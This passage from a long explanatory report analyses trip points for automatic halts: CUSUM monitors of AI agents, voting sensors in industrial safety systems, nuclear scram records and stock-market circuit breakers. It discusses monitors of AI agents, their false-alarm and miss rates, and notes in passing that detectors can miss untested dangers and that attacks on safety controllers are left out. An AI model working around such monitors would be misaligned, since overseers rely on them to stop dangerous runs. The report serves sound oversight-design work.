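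With a trip point of 4.6, which corresponds to a 100-fold rise in the odds, the readings low, high, low, high, high, high bring the total to 0, 1.61, 1.02, 2.63, 4.24 and 5.85, so the halt fires on the sixth reading. The calculation is fast enough to repeat at every step. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a CUSUM monitor for AI agents that learns only from healthy runs and takes about 200 microseconds per step.

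Engineers measure CUSUM's false trips by the average number of samples before a false alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows that raising the trip point makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. In its example, the average of a noisy signal rises slightly at sample 500. With the trip point at 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 samples later. With the trip point at 1, it would react faster, but it gives a false alarm at sample 112.

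The delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time to a false alarm. By Xie and colleagues' approximation, the detector in the example would take about 18 readings to detect a danger if it allowed one false alarm per 10,000 readings. Allowing only one per million would make false alarms a hundred times rarer and increase the delay by half, to about 27 readings.

Even one false trip per million readings can mean frequent stops across a large fleet. At one reading per second, a single agent would have a false trip every twelve days or so on average, but a company running 1,000 agents would have one about every 17 minutes. The formula also assumes that readings are independent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that readings from a language model may depend on what came before and may keep changing after the first shift.

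Two recent methods apply sequential testing to AI agents, although they aim to end failing tasks early rather than prevent disasters. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) turns an AI verifier's step-by-step scores into a running total of evidence that a run is failing. If the total is exact, a successful run has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long it lasts. In practice the totals are estimates, so the researchers set the trip point using past successful runs. On one set of questions, with a permitted false alarm rate of 40%, their method flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores instead flagged 84% of failing runs and 60% of successful ones.

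A halt for rare dangers would need a limit on false alarms hundreds of times stricter, and enough data to support it. Sadhuka and colleagues' formula requires about 3,000 harmless runs to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. The guarantee holds only if future runs resemble those.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, built a monitor that adds up signs of trouble in a coding agent's work, such as repeated actions and failed commands. It cut the text the agent processed or produced by 34%, but stopped 13.6% of the runs that should have continued. A rate that high can be tolerable here, because only 18% of the agent's answers were correct without the monitor and a false stop loses one attempt at a programming problem.

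For network security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly when few users are hackers, and ignoring the signals, which makes the detector useless.

### When nobody knows L or the base rate

The cost rule needs a figure for L, and Bayes' rule needs a base rate. For a new kind of danger, both may be guesses, but only their product matters, which makes the task slightly easier. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that changing the costs and base rates leaves the best classifier unchanged as long as the ratio between the two classes' products of cost and base rate stays the same.

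In the million-task example, false trips cost an average of $10 per task. Since the halt catches 90% of dangers, it saves money if those dangers would otherwise cost more than about $11 per task. A one in 100,000 chance of losing $10 million is an expected loss of $100 per task, and so is a one in 100 million chance of losing $10 billion. The designer has to estimate only the expected loss, though for a new danger it may be almost as uncertain as the probability and size of the loss.

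A record with no severe incidents puts only a loose upper limit on their base rate. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them during the company's own deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level.

If none of ten million runs is dangerous, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous runs is below about three in ten million. At that upper limit, the halt in the example would be worth its cost only if L exceeded about $37 million. But the calculation assumes that the monitor would have recognised a dangerous run and that future runs will resemble past ones. The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model, so a record from released models might have been a poor guide. Axelsson admits that even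 his base rates for network intrusions, a far more familiar danger, were "subjective".

A record of past losses can mislead in the same way. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 dangerous tasks do $100,000 of damage each and the other does $10 billion. The average loss is about $10.1 million, but a company that has seen only the smaller incidents will estimate it at $100,000 and leave out a halt it needs. At ten dangerous tasks per million, the largest loss would appear once in every 100 million tasks, on average.

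If L has no upper limit, as some people argue for a danger that could kill everyone, C/(C + L) shrinks towards zero and the rule calls for a stop at the slightest suspicion. Since every detector misses some dangers, the same reasoning leads to never running the system. Anyone who runs it is acting as if the expected loss were finite, and could be asked to state the figure.

When people can agree only on a range for L, they can compare the worst regret from each choice. Suppose L lies between $500,000 and $10 million. Installing the single-detector halt costs the company $5.5 million if the low figure is right, while leaving it out forgoes $80 million if the high figure is right. Choosing the smaller worst regret favours the halt. However, the answer depends heavily on the top of the range, so people who disagree about L can end up arguing about which extreme cases to include.

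Even when the figures are accurate, the people who choose the trip point may not bear the costs of both false trips and missed dangers. Suppose a dangerous task would do $10 million of damage to the public, but the company would pay only $500,000 of it. The company's threshold is then about 2%, and the single-detector halt would lose it $5.5 million per million tasks. If everyone's losses are counted, the threshold is 0.1% and the halt gains $80 million per million tasks. The opposite can happen if a regulator chooses the trip point, since officials may be blamed for a disaster but pay nothing for false stops. Customers can lose out whether the company or the regulator chooses. The bank in Elkan's example counts a wrongly refused purchase as a $20 loss to itself, even if the refusal leaves the customer without a hotel room.

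## How do industrial safety systems limit false trips?

Engineers limit false trips in process plants largely by having several sensors vote on whether to trip and by repairing a faulty sensor before a second one fails. Their task is easier than setting a trip point for AI agents because many false trips in plants come from broken equipment rather than a misread situation. Engineers can record how often equipment breaks and calculate how often those failures will stop the plant.

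### A limit for every safety function

A safety instrumented system consists of the sensors, logic and final elements that protect a plant. Each protective task it performs, such as cutting off the feed to a vessel when its pressure reaches 13 bar, is a safety function. Vatn writes in *TPK4120*, the notes for a Norwegian university course on reliability, that such a system must act when a real demand occurs and must not act otherwise.

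The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers those in the process industry. Clause 10.3.2 of IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum allowable false-trip rate for each safety function (Ye, 2020, *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*), but they choose the figure themselves.

Lost production is one reason for the limit, but Ye also gives two safety reasons. Operators who stop trusting a safety function may bypass it, and people can make mistakes when they investigate a needless stop and restart the process.

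Even so, Ye reports that safety engineers often overlook the requirement because they focus on whether the function will work when needed. Neither standard gives a formula for false trips. An American technical report does, but Ye found that its formula for one four-sensor arrangement was wrong.

### Faults that stop the plant and faults that stay hidden

If a wire to the vessel's pressure switch breaks, the feed valve closes and operators notice. Engineers call this a safe failure. If the switch's contacts weld together, the fault stays hidden until the pressure rises and the switch fails to respond. This is a dangerous failure, and technicians can find it before then only by testing the switch.

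Safe failures determine the false-trip rate, while dangerous failures determine the probability of failure on demand, the average chance over time that the safety function is not working.

Suppose a switch develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of λ<sub>D</sub> per hour, and technicians test it every T hours. A fault is about equally likely to appear at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The probability of failure on demand is therefore about λ<sub>D</sub>T/2, and testing twice as often would halve it. With two such faults per million hours and one test a year, the probability is 0.0088, or one missed demand in 114.

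IEC 61508 uses this probability to define its four safety integrity levels for functions that seldom have to act. Level 1 covers probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01, and each further level is ten times stricter.

### Letting the sensors vote

*Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, a guide by the consultancy Kenexis, describes two ways to wire a pair of pressure switches into the relay's circuit. In series, the current has to pass through both switches, so either one can stop the feed by opening. This is one-out-of-two voting, or 1oo2. In parallel, the current can pass through either switch, so the feed stops only when both open. This is two-out-of-two voting, or 2oo2.

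Two-out-of-three voting (2oo3) can be done without software, using three switches, A, B and C, each with two sets of contacts. The engineer connects A and B in parallel, does the same with B and C and with A and C, and then joins the three pairs in series. If one switch opens, current still flows through every pair. If any two open, the pair they share breaks the circuit and the feed stops.

The formulas below follow from Ye's general ones. A channel is one sensor with its wiring. In the formulas, λ<sub>S</sub> is the rate of safe failures in one channel, R is the average repair time, and β is the share of failures that have a common cause and so affect every channel at once.

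| Voting | False-trip rate | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λ<sub>S</sub> | λ<sub>D</sub>T/2 |
| 1oo2 | 2λ<sub>S</sub> | ((1 − β)λ<sub>D</sub>T)²/3 + βλ<sub>D</sub>T/2 |
| 2oo2 | 2((1 − β)λ<sub>S</sub>)²R + βλ<sub>S</sub> | λ<sub>D</sub>T |
| 2oo3 | 6((1 − β)λ<sub>S</sub>)²R + βλ<sub>S</sub> | ((1 − β)λ<sub>D</sub>T)² + βλ<sub>D</sub>T/2 |

In a 2oo3 system, the three channels together produce a first false vote at a rate of 3λ<sub>S</sub>. That vote stops the plant only if one of the other two channels also fails before technicians repair the first, which has a probability of about 2λ<sub>S</sub>R. The false-trip rate from independent failures is therefore about 6λ<sub>S</sub>²R. A common-cause failure makes all three channels vote at once, so these failures add βλ<sub>S</sub> to the rate.

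Suppose each channel has ten safe failures and two hidden dangerous failures per million hours. Technicians test the channels once a year and repair known faults within 24 hours, and 5% of failures have a common cause.

| Voting | False trips per year | Average time between false trips | Probability of failure on demand | Missed demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.088 | 11 years | 0.0088 | 1 in 114 |
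| 1oo2 | 0.175 | 6 years | 0.0005 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 2oo2 | 0.0044 | 226 years | 0.0175 | 1 in 57 |
| 2oo3 | 0.0045 | 223 years | 0.0007 | 1 in 1,400 |

Compared with a single switch, 2oo3 voting cuts false trips by a factor of 19 and missed demands by a factor of 12. 1oo2 voting misses slightly fewer demands than 2oo3 but has 39 times as many false trips. 2oo2 voting has about as few false trips as 2oo3 but misses about 24 times as many demands.

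M-out-of-N voting still works after N − M dangerous failures and doesn't trip falsely until M channels have failed safe. Tolerating one failure of each kind takes at least three channels. The two-out-of-three arrangement is the most expensive and complex of the four, so Kenexis advises plants to use a single device wherever that meets both targets.

The low false-trip rate depends on prompt repairs. Once one of the three channels has failed safe, one more false vote will stop the plant. If repairs took 30 days instead of one, the false-trip rate in the example would rise from 0.0045 to 0.0078 per year.

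### Common causes set the floor

Common causes account for 97% of the false trips in the 2oo3 arrangement and 61% of its missed demands. If the three channels failed independently, the plant would have a false trip about once in 7,900 years rather than once in 223.

A calculation that leaves out common causes can greatly overstate how much voting reduces false trips. In Kenexis' worked example, 2oo2 voting cuts the false-trip rate about 1,500-fold. The figures match the formulas with β, the share of failures that have a common cause, set to zero. With β at 5%, the reduction could not exceed twentyfold, however quickly technicians made repairs.

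Adding sensors of the same kind doesn't eliminate failures that affect all of them at once. A fourth channel, with any two able to trip the plant, would lower the probability of failure on demand from 0.0007 to 0.0004 and leave false trips at about 0.0046 per year. It wouldn't protect against a technician setting every sensor wrongly or a design flaw they all share. Vatn lists maintenance errors, design faults and excessive stress among the causes of such shared failures.

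The 5% is an assumption, and the false-trip rate for 2oo3 rises almost in proportion to it. Using a single figure for all failures is also a simplification, because safe and dangerous failures can have different shared causes, as Lundteigen and Rausand point out in their lecture slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*. For example, a stuck actuator keeps a valve from closing when it should, but it can't make the valve close by mistake.

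The formulas also assume that a common cause disables every channel. PDS, a method from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, allows for causes that disable only some of them. Vatn's notes give the PDS correction factor for 2oo3 voting as 2.0, relative to a pair of channels. In the example, that factor would double the floor on the false-trip rate, and the plant would have a false trip about once in 114 years.

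Designers can reduce the common-cause share by making the channels less alike, for example by using sensors from different makers, giving each its own power supply, or measuring temperature as well as pressure. Testing the channels at different times reduces the contribution from independent failures. For a 1oo2 pair, Vatn calculates that testing one channel midway between the tests of the other cuts this contribution to the probability of failure on demand by 38%.

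### False trips that sensor voting doesn't prevent

Sensors can also trip a plant while working as designed. Lundteigen and Rausand call these events false demands. A flame detector may mistake reflected sunlight for a fire, or it may correctly detect the flame of a welder's torch. Three flame detectors facing the welder will all vote to trip. Lundteigen and Rausand add the rate of false demands to the rate from equipment failures, so a function with very reliable parts can still trip often.

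The logic and the valves can cause false trips too. Ye describes a gas pipeline with three pressure sensors in a two-out-of-three (2oo3) vote, one logic unit and two shutdown valves, either of which can stop the flow. The second valve is a backup in case the first one sticks, but it can also close by mistake.

The false-trip rates of the sensors, logic unit and valves add up. At the failure rates in the example, the sensors would cause 0.0045 false trips per year, the logic unit 0.088 and the valves 0.175, so the pipeline would stop needlessly about once every four years. The sensors would cause less than 2% of those stops, so an engineer who wanted fewer would have to work on the valves and the logic unit.

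### What the reactor record shows

Nuclear plants have one of the longest public records of trips. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* defines a scram, or reactor trip, as a sudden shutdown, usually by rapid insertion of control rods. A scram can be automatic or ordered by an operator.

US reactors had 285 unplanned trips in 1988 and 48 in 2019, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). The median number of automatic trips per reactor fell from 7.3 in 1980 to zero by the end of the 1990s. An unofficial tally, NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, gives a recent average of about 41 trips a year, and 19 in 2026 by early June. It counts 464 automatic and 315 manual trips since 2011, so operators ordered about 40% of the total.

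US reactors had about 3.8 trips per reactor-year of operation in 1988 and 0.5 in 2019, so the number of reactors doesn't explain the fall. These rates are based on the Institute's totals and the combined operating time of US reactors each year, which Johnson and Ma (2023) give in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*.

These totals include correct trips, and it is hard to establish what share were false. Johnson and Ma put spurious reactor trips in a broad category called general transients, along with turbine trips, partial losses of feedwater and some manual trips. The events in this category did not directly impair the removal of the heat that reactor fuel gives off after a shutdown. The category fell from 237 events in 1988 to 34 in 2022, so there must have been far fewer than 237 false trips a year by 2022, but either total could include many or few of them.

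Even with a complete list of causes, people could still dispute whether some trips were false. Idaho National Laboratory's *Rates of Initiating Events at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants 1988–2002* (2003) explains that analysts classify each trip by the first event that led to it. If a faulty signal stops the turbine, the reactor may then trip because the turbine is no longer using its steam. The reactor's protection would then be responding correctly to a real disturbance caused by a false turbine trip.

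The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, attributes the decline partly to work on single-point vulnerabilities, which are components whose failure alone can trip a plant. This work reduces real upsets as well as false trips, so the decline can't be credited to better voting.

The regulator also gave plants a reason to reduce trips. One of its performance indicators is the number of unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, or about a year of running time. The indicator counts both manual and automatic scrams (Nuclear Energy Institute, 2026). This rewards plants for removing the causes of trips, but it could also make an operator hesitate before ordering a shutdown.

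In NukeWorker's tally, reactors took about 11 days on average to return to full power after a trip. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that produced nothing for 11 days would lose about $10.6 million in sales at $40 per megawatt-hour. A typical false trip probably costs less than this rough estimate, because power returns gradually and the average includes trips that followed serious equipment damage.

### Stopping and restarting can cause accidents

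The term "safe failure" refers to the protective equipment, and the plant may still be in danger afterwards. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an outlet valve that closes by mistake on a production separator (a vessel that separates oil, gas and water), while fluid keeps arriving with nowhere to go. They also note that shutdowns and start-ups put extra stress on equipment.

Restarting is dangerous partly because temperatures, pressures and liquid levels are changing and operators do much of the work by hand. In 1998, pumps that circulated warm oil tripped at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, and part of the plant became extremely cold. When workers got the warm oil flowing again, a chilled steel heat exchanger cracked. The explosion and fire killed two people and cut off gas to most of the state of Victoria.

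Restarting a unit and shutting one down are both hazardous. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, operators restarting a unit after maintenance overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. In 2008, workers restarting a pesticide unit at a Bayer plant in West Virginia bypassed a safety interlock, and the explosion that followed killed two of them. The 2018 explosion at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, happened while workers were shutting down a unit for maintenance.

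Of the four accidents, only Longford followed a trip, and nobody has shown that the trip was false. The accidents show how a restart or shutdown can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often a false trip leads to an accident.

A needless reactor shutdown carries some risk because each shutdown relies on other equipment to cool the reactor. The Nuclear Energy Institute used the regulator's models of six types of reactor to compare the risk of core damage under older and current failure data. The estimated risk fell by a factor of 4.3 on average. The drop in initiating events, the disturbances that force a reactor to shut down, would alone have cut it by a factor of 3.0. These events include real upsets as well as false trips, and the figures are model estimates rather than accident counts.

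### What carries over to AI

The formulas apply most directly to the hardware around an AI detector, such as its relays, power supplies and network links. Small failure rates add up quickly in a large installation. If each of 100,000 chips had its own 2oo3 halt with the false-trip rate in the example, the installation would have about 450 false trips a year, compared with about 24 a day with single-channel halts. These figures only illustrate the scale, because nobody has measured the rates for chip halts.

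Digital equipment fits the formulas less well than pressure switches do. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) attributes 19 of the unexpected reactor trips between 2016 and 2023, about 5.6%, to failures in digital controls. Some of those trips may have been correct responses to real disturbances that the failures caused. Of the 43 digital events in the safety reports for those years, 20 involved software. Software doesn't wear out as a valve does, but a design error is present in every copy from the start and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise.

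An earlier study that Liu and colleagues describe found 97 digital events in reports from 2005 to 2015, of which 18 (19%) were potential or confirmed common-cause failures. That share is well above the 5% in the worked example, but the two aren't directly comparable, because plants were only required to report events that were significant for safety, and common-cause failures are more likely to meet that standard.

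Liu and colleagues also found that the records often lack the operating hours and numbers of demands needed to calculate failure rates. In a broader industry database, 88.5% of hardware-related digital events and 61.2% of software-related ones had no known cause. If a heavily regulated industry can't yet calculate these rates reliably, companies that have just begun to install automatic halts on AI systems are unlikely to do better.

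The assumptions behind the formulas fit AI detectors worst. Three copies of the same classifier will make the same mistake on the same harmless task, so voting between them won't prevent the resulting false trip. Different models may also make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on similar data. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between language models' errors. If β in the worked example were 39% to match, 2oo3 voting would reduce both false trips and missed demands by a factor of only about 2.5. The comparison is rough because Kohli measured wrong answers, not equipment failures.

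Repairs and tests also work differently for AI detectors. A plant can restart once a technician replaces a faulty pressure switch, but an AI detector that wrongly stops a harmless task will probably stop it again after a restart, unless someone changes the detector or exempts the task. A technician can also check a pressure switch by applying 13 bar to it. No single test does the same for a detector of dangerous behaviour, which may pass every test its developers thought of and still miss a danger that those tests didn't cover. The formulas also leave out deliberate attacks, including attacks on the safety controllers.

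The requirement in IEC 61511 is easier to apply to AI systems than the formulas, because designers must decide in advance how many false trips they will accept. Suppose a company running 1,000 agents sets a limit of one false trip a week across all of them. Each agent could then average only one about every 19 years. If each agent used the CUSUM monitor with one false alarm per million readings, at one reading per second, the company would have roughly 600 false trips a week.

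## What have automatic trading halts done to the markets they stop?

Unlike the pressure in a vessel, share prices may depend on where the trip point is set, because investors know the level at which trading will stop and can act before the market reaches it. US exchanges have had automatic halts since 1988, so there is a long public record of when they fired. It is harder to establish whether they helped, and people who have studied the same halts disagree.

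### Halting the whole market

The US market-wide halts, also called circuit breakers, respond to falls in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. A fall of 7% from the previous day's close stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Each of these two halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

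*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges with advisers from large trading firms, describes how a market-wide halt works. A shared data system receives a new index value every second and compares it with the three levels. When the index reaches one, the system alerts the exchanges, and each exchange halts the securities it lists. After 15 minutes, the exchanges restart trading with auctions, which match waiting buy and sell orders at a single price.

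The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) runs a market in S&P 500 futures, which are contracts that let investors bet on the index's later value. In March 2020, it did not receive the automatic alert, so its staff stopped trading by hand when they heard the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts.

The exchanges have moved the thresholds several times, usually after an event made the old ones look wrong. They introduced the first halts after the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. Those halts were triggered by falls of 250 and 400 points, then equal to 12% and 19%. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. By 27 October 1997 the exchanges had raised the lower threshold to 350 points, but a fall of only 4.54% tripped it that day. Prices kept falling after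 trading restarted, and the second halt closed the market for the day.

Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, concluded that the thresholds had been much too low. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the staff found little evidence of the shortage of buyers and sellers that would justify a halt. The exchanges raised the levels to 10%, 20% and 30%. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes, without a halt. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m. The exchanges then adopted the present levels on a trial basis, and the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) made them permanent.

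### Halting a single stock

A separate system, called limit up-limit down, covers individual securities. It sets a price band around each security's reference price, which is normally the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. For most shares above $3, the band is 5% either way for larger companies and 10% for smaller ones.

The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a larger company's share with a reference price of $25. Its band runs from $23.75 to $26.25, and exchanges must prevent trades outside it. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state". Trading continues normally if someone accepts the offer or the seller withdraws it within 15 seconds. Otherwise, trading in the share pauses for at least five minutes. Because the band moves with recent trades, it stops a sudden fall, but a share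 can still lose half its value over a day if it declines gradually.

The 15 seconds serve the same purpose as waiting for more readings before stopping an AI agent. In 2025, only 10,763 of 97,195 limit states (11%) led to a pause, which is about 43 pauses per trading day, or roughly one per security over the year. In 2024 there were 75,217 limit states and 8,787 pauses. The committee, which represents the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, saw no need to adjust the bands.

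According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), investors can trade at prices far from what a share is worth if price bands are too wide, while bands that are too narrow cause needless pauses that keep the price from adjusting to news.

The order also changed a rule that had been causing needless pauses. The bands used to be twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day, until 9:45 a.m. A disproportionate number of pauses came at or just after 9:45, and the exchanges showed that the narrowing of the bands caused pauses unrelated to volatility. Past data suggested that using the narrow bands from the start could quadruple limit states and pauses in the opening minutes. The exchanges argued that the number would fall instead, because traders would adjust their quotes to fit the new bands.

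In May 2026 the exchanges asked to extend price bands to overnight trading, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) reproduces the proposal, under which most bands would stay fixed all night. These bands would be based on two prices, the day's close and the last sizeable trade before 7:45 p.m., and would run from 20% below the lower price to 20% above the higher one. If a share closed at $50 and the later trade was at $60, it could trade overnight between $40 and $72. The exchanges accept that the bands could keep some prices from adjusting fully, but consider them worthwhile because errors are more likely when few people are trading.

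### How a known threshold can attract the market

Investors who expect a halt may rush to sell before it happens and so help trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) derive it from a mathematical model of a stock market in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, and Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) explain the mechanism in an earlier draft.

In the draft's model, the market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls to (1 − α)S<sub>0</sub>, where S<sub>0</sub> is the opening price and α is the largest permitted fall. There are two groups of investors, one more optimistic than the other. Without a halt, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. If the optimists own 80% of the wealth and value the stock at 100, and the pessimists value it at 90, the price is about 98.

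The optimists borrow money to buy extra shares. While the market is open, they can limit their losses by selling as the price falls. They can't sell during a halt, so further bad news could wipe them out. They therefore have to pay off their loans by the time the halt begins, which means selling shares to the pessimists. The pessimists will pay only 90, so the price has to fall towards 90 as the halt approaches, even without bad news.

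Optimists who foresee this start selling earlier. Prices therefore swing more as the threshold gets closer, which makes the market more likely to reach it. The effect is small far from the threshold, and it disappears very close to it, where the price would almost certainly have fallen that far anyway. The effect is stronger when there are fewer pessimists. If pessimists owned 80% of the wealth in the example, the price would start at about 92 and have only 2 to fall.

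This makes it harder to choose a trip point. Price records from before a halt existed show how often the market would have crossed the threshold with nobody trying to get out before a halt. The 2017 draft warns that a regulator who relies on them could badly underestimate how often the halt will fire and set the threshold too tight.

In the draft, the halt always leaves investors worse off, because it blocks trades that let them share risk and the modelled market has no defect for it to correct. The 2024 version finds that a halt does harm when investors trade mainly to share risk, but can protect them from their own mistakes when they trade mainly on irrational beliefs.

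A different trigger might weaken the magnet effect. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019), a halt triggered by volatility has milder side effects than one triggered by the price level. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT and co-author of both versions of *The Dark Side*, wants regulators to go further and look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone (interview in Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). But disorder is harder to define than a 7% fall, so such a halt would depend more on judgement.

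### China's four-day experiment

China introduced market-wide halts on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index, in either direction, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% limit less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the halts starting the next day.

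In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues compared those four days with the ten trading days before them, using minute-by-minute prices of futures on the index. They counted price jumps, meaning sudden moves too large for ordinary volatility to explain. They found 13 jumps in the 2,700 minutes before the halts existed (0.48% of minutes) and 10 in the 624 minutes with the halts in place (1.60%). The average jump was more than twice as large with the halts in place.

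The whole market was more volatile in those four days, so this difference alone does not prove a magnet effect. Stronger evidence is that jumps became more likely as the index approached the 5% limit. The researchers found no such pattern in an earlier period without halts, when the index moved far enough that it would have triggered them. But neither ordinary volatility nor the chance of a price fall rose near the limit, and the main result is based on ten jumps. Jian and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can observe what those four days would have been like without the halts.

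### Four US halts in ten days

The US market-wide halts did not fire between October 1997 and March 2020. They then fired four times as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, each time at the 7% level.

| March 2020 | Halt began | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| Monday 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| Wednesday 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

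The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without doing harm, and that neither the 7% nor the 13% threshold acted as a magnet by pulling prices towards it. One of its arguments is that the index kept falling after each restart, so it cannot have been drawn to 7% specifically. This is weak evidence, because the 7% halt could not be triggered again that day and investors no longer had reason to fear it. It is more persuasive that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March and then turned back. On 4 April 2025, after the US announced new tariffs, it also fell about 6% without reaching the threshold. However, a magnet effect would only make a halt more likely, so two near misses cannot rule it out.

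Kodres came to the opposite view of the same four days in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, a note published by MIT. Prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold, which Kodres took as a sign of the magnet effect. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after S&P 500 futures had fallen by their 5% overnight limit. Much of the fall therefore reflected overnight news, and there was little time for a rush of selling to develop.

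Kodres nevertheless thinks a halt can help even if it calms no one, because it gives computer systems time to catch up with a backlog of trades. It also lets clearing houses, which guarantee that both sides of a trade will pay, check on their members and collect money from those with losses.

*New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* reports on a World Federation of Exchanges study of stocks just inside and just outside the S&P 500. After the halts, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased. Traders also tended to hold back just before the halts, the reverse of a magnet effect. The Federation represents exchanges, so it has an interest in the result. Its before-and-after comparison is also limited, because halts trigger when prices are moving unusually fast, and prices would often have calmed down without them.

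*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tries to address this problem with difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group under study. It found that the halts made prices more volatile immediately after trading resumed and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. It also found that they increased trading, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most, and concludes that they helped to stabilise the market overall. These findings match the Federation's on the overall benefit but not on the first minutes after a restart. The method is also limited because the halts stopped every US stock at once, so any unhalted comparison has to come from another time or place, where conditions may have been different.

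Chen told Vereckey that the data from March 2020 showed "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

### Why the evidence on the magnet effect is mixed

The four US halts are too few to settle the matter, so researchers have looked for larger samples. Chen and colleagues used S&P 500 futures prices from 2013 to 2020 to study how the market behaved at different distances from the threshold for a halt. Vereckey reports that volatility and trading volume rose as the market got closer, and sharp falls became more likely. This fits the researchers' model, but markets that have already fallen several percent tend to be volatile whether or not a halt is near.

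*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 automatic interruptions on two European trading venues and found no rush to trade before the halt. Instead, trading slowed and became less aggressive as prices approached the limit, and falling prices began to recover before the interruption. The results were the same whether or not the venue disclosed its limits. If traders had been rushing to trade before a limit they knew about, the rush should have been greater where limits were disclosed.

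Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found a mix of the two patterns in nine halts across six countries in March 2020. Prices moved faster as they approached the limit, but in most cases fewer shares changed hands.

The length of the halts may explain part of the disagreement. The European interruptions were short, so a trader caught in one lost little. In China, a trader who failed to sell before the 7% limit was stuck until the next day. The 2017 draft supports this explanation, since its model closes the market for the rest of the day and the effect is stronger earlier in the session, when a halt would remove more trading time. Nobody has tested the explanation by varying only the length of a halt.

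### 24 August 2015: one halt sets off another

US share prices fell sharply on the morning of 24 August 2015, after losses in China. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts that day. An SEC commissioner cited an estimate that exchange-traded funds accounted for about 85% of them (Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*).

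An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares and trades like a single share. Dealers normally keep its price close to the value of the basket. If the price falls below that value, they buy the fund and sell the shares it holds. But that morning, many of those shares were not trading on their home exchange. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opens some stocks by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 a.m. it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it lists. These figures come from an SEC staff note summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

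Dealers who could not value or sell the baskets had good reason to avoid the funds. For exchange-traded products, the volume of orders waiting near the current price fell by more than 90% just as investors were rushing to sell. Fund prices collapsed and hit their price bands. Some funds then reopened at inaccurate prices and were halted again. In 2017 the exchanges changed the rules so trading could resume only after an auction on the security's home exchange.

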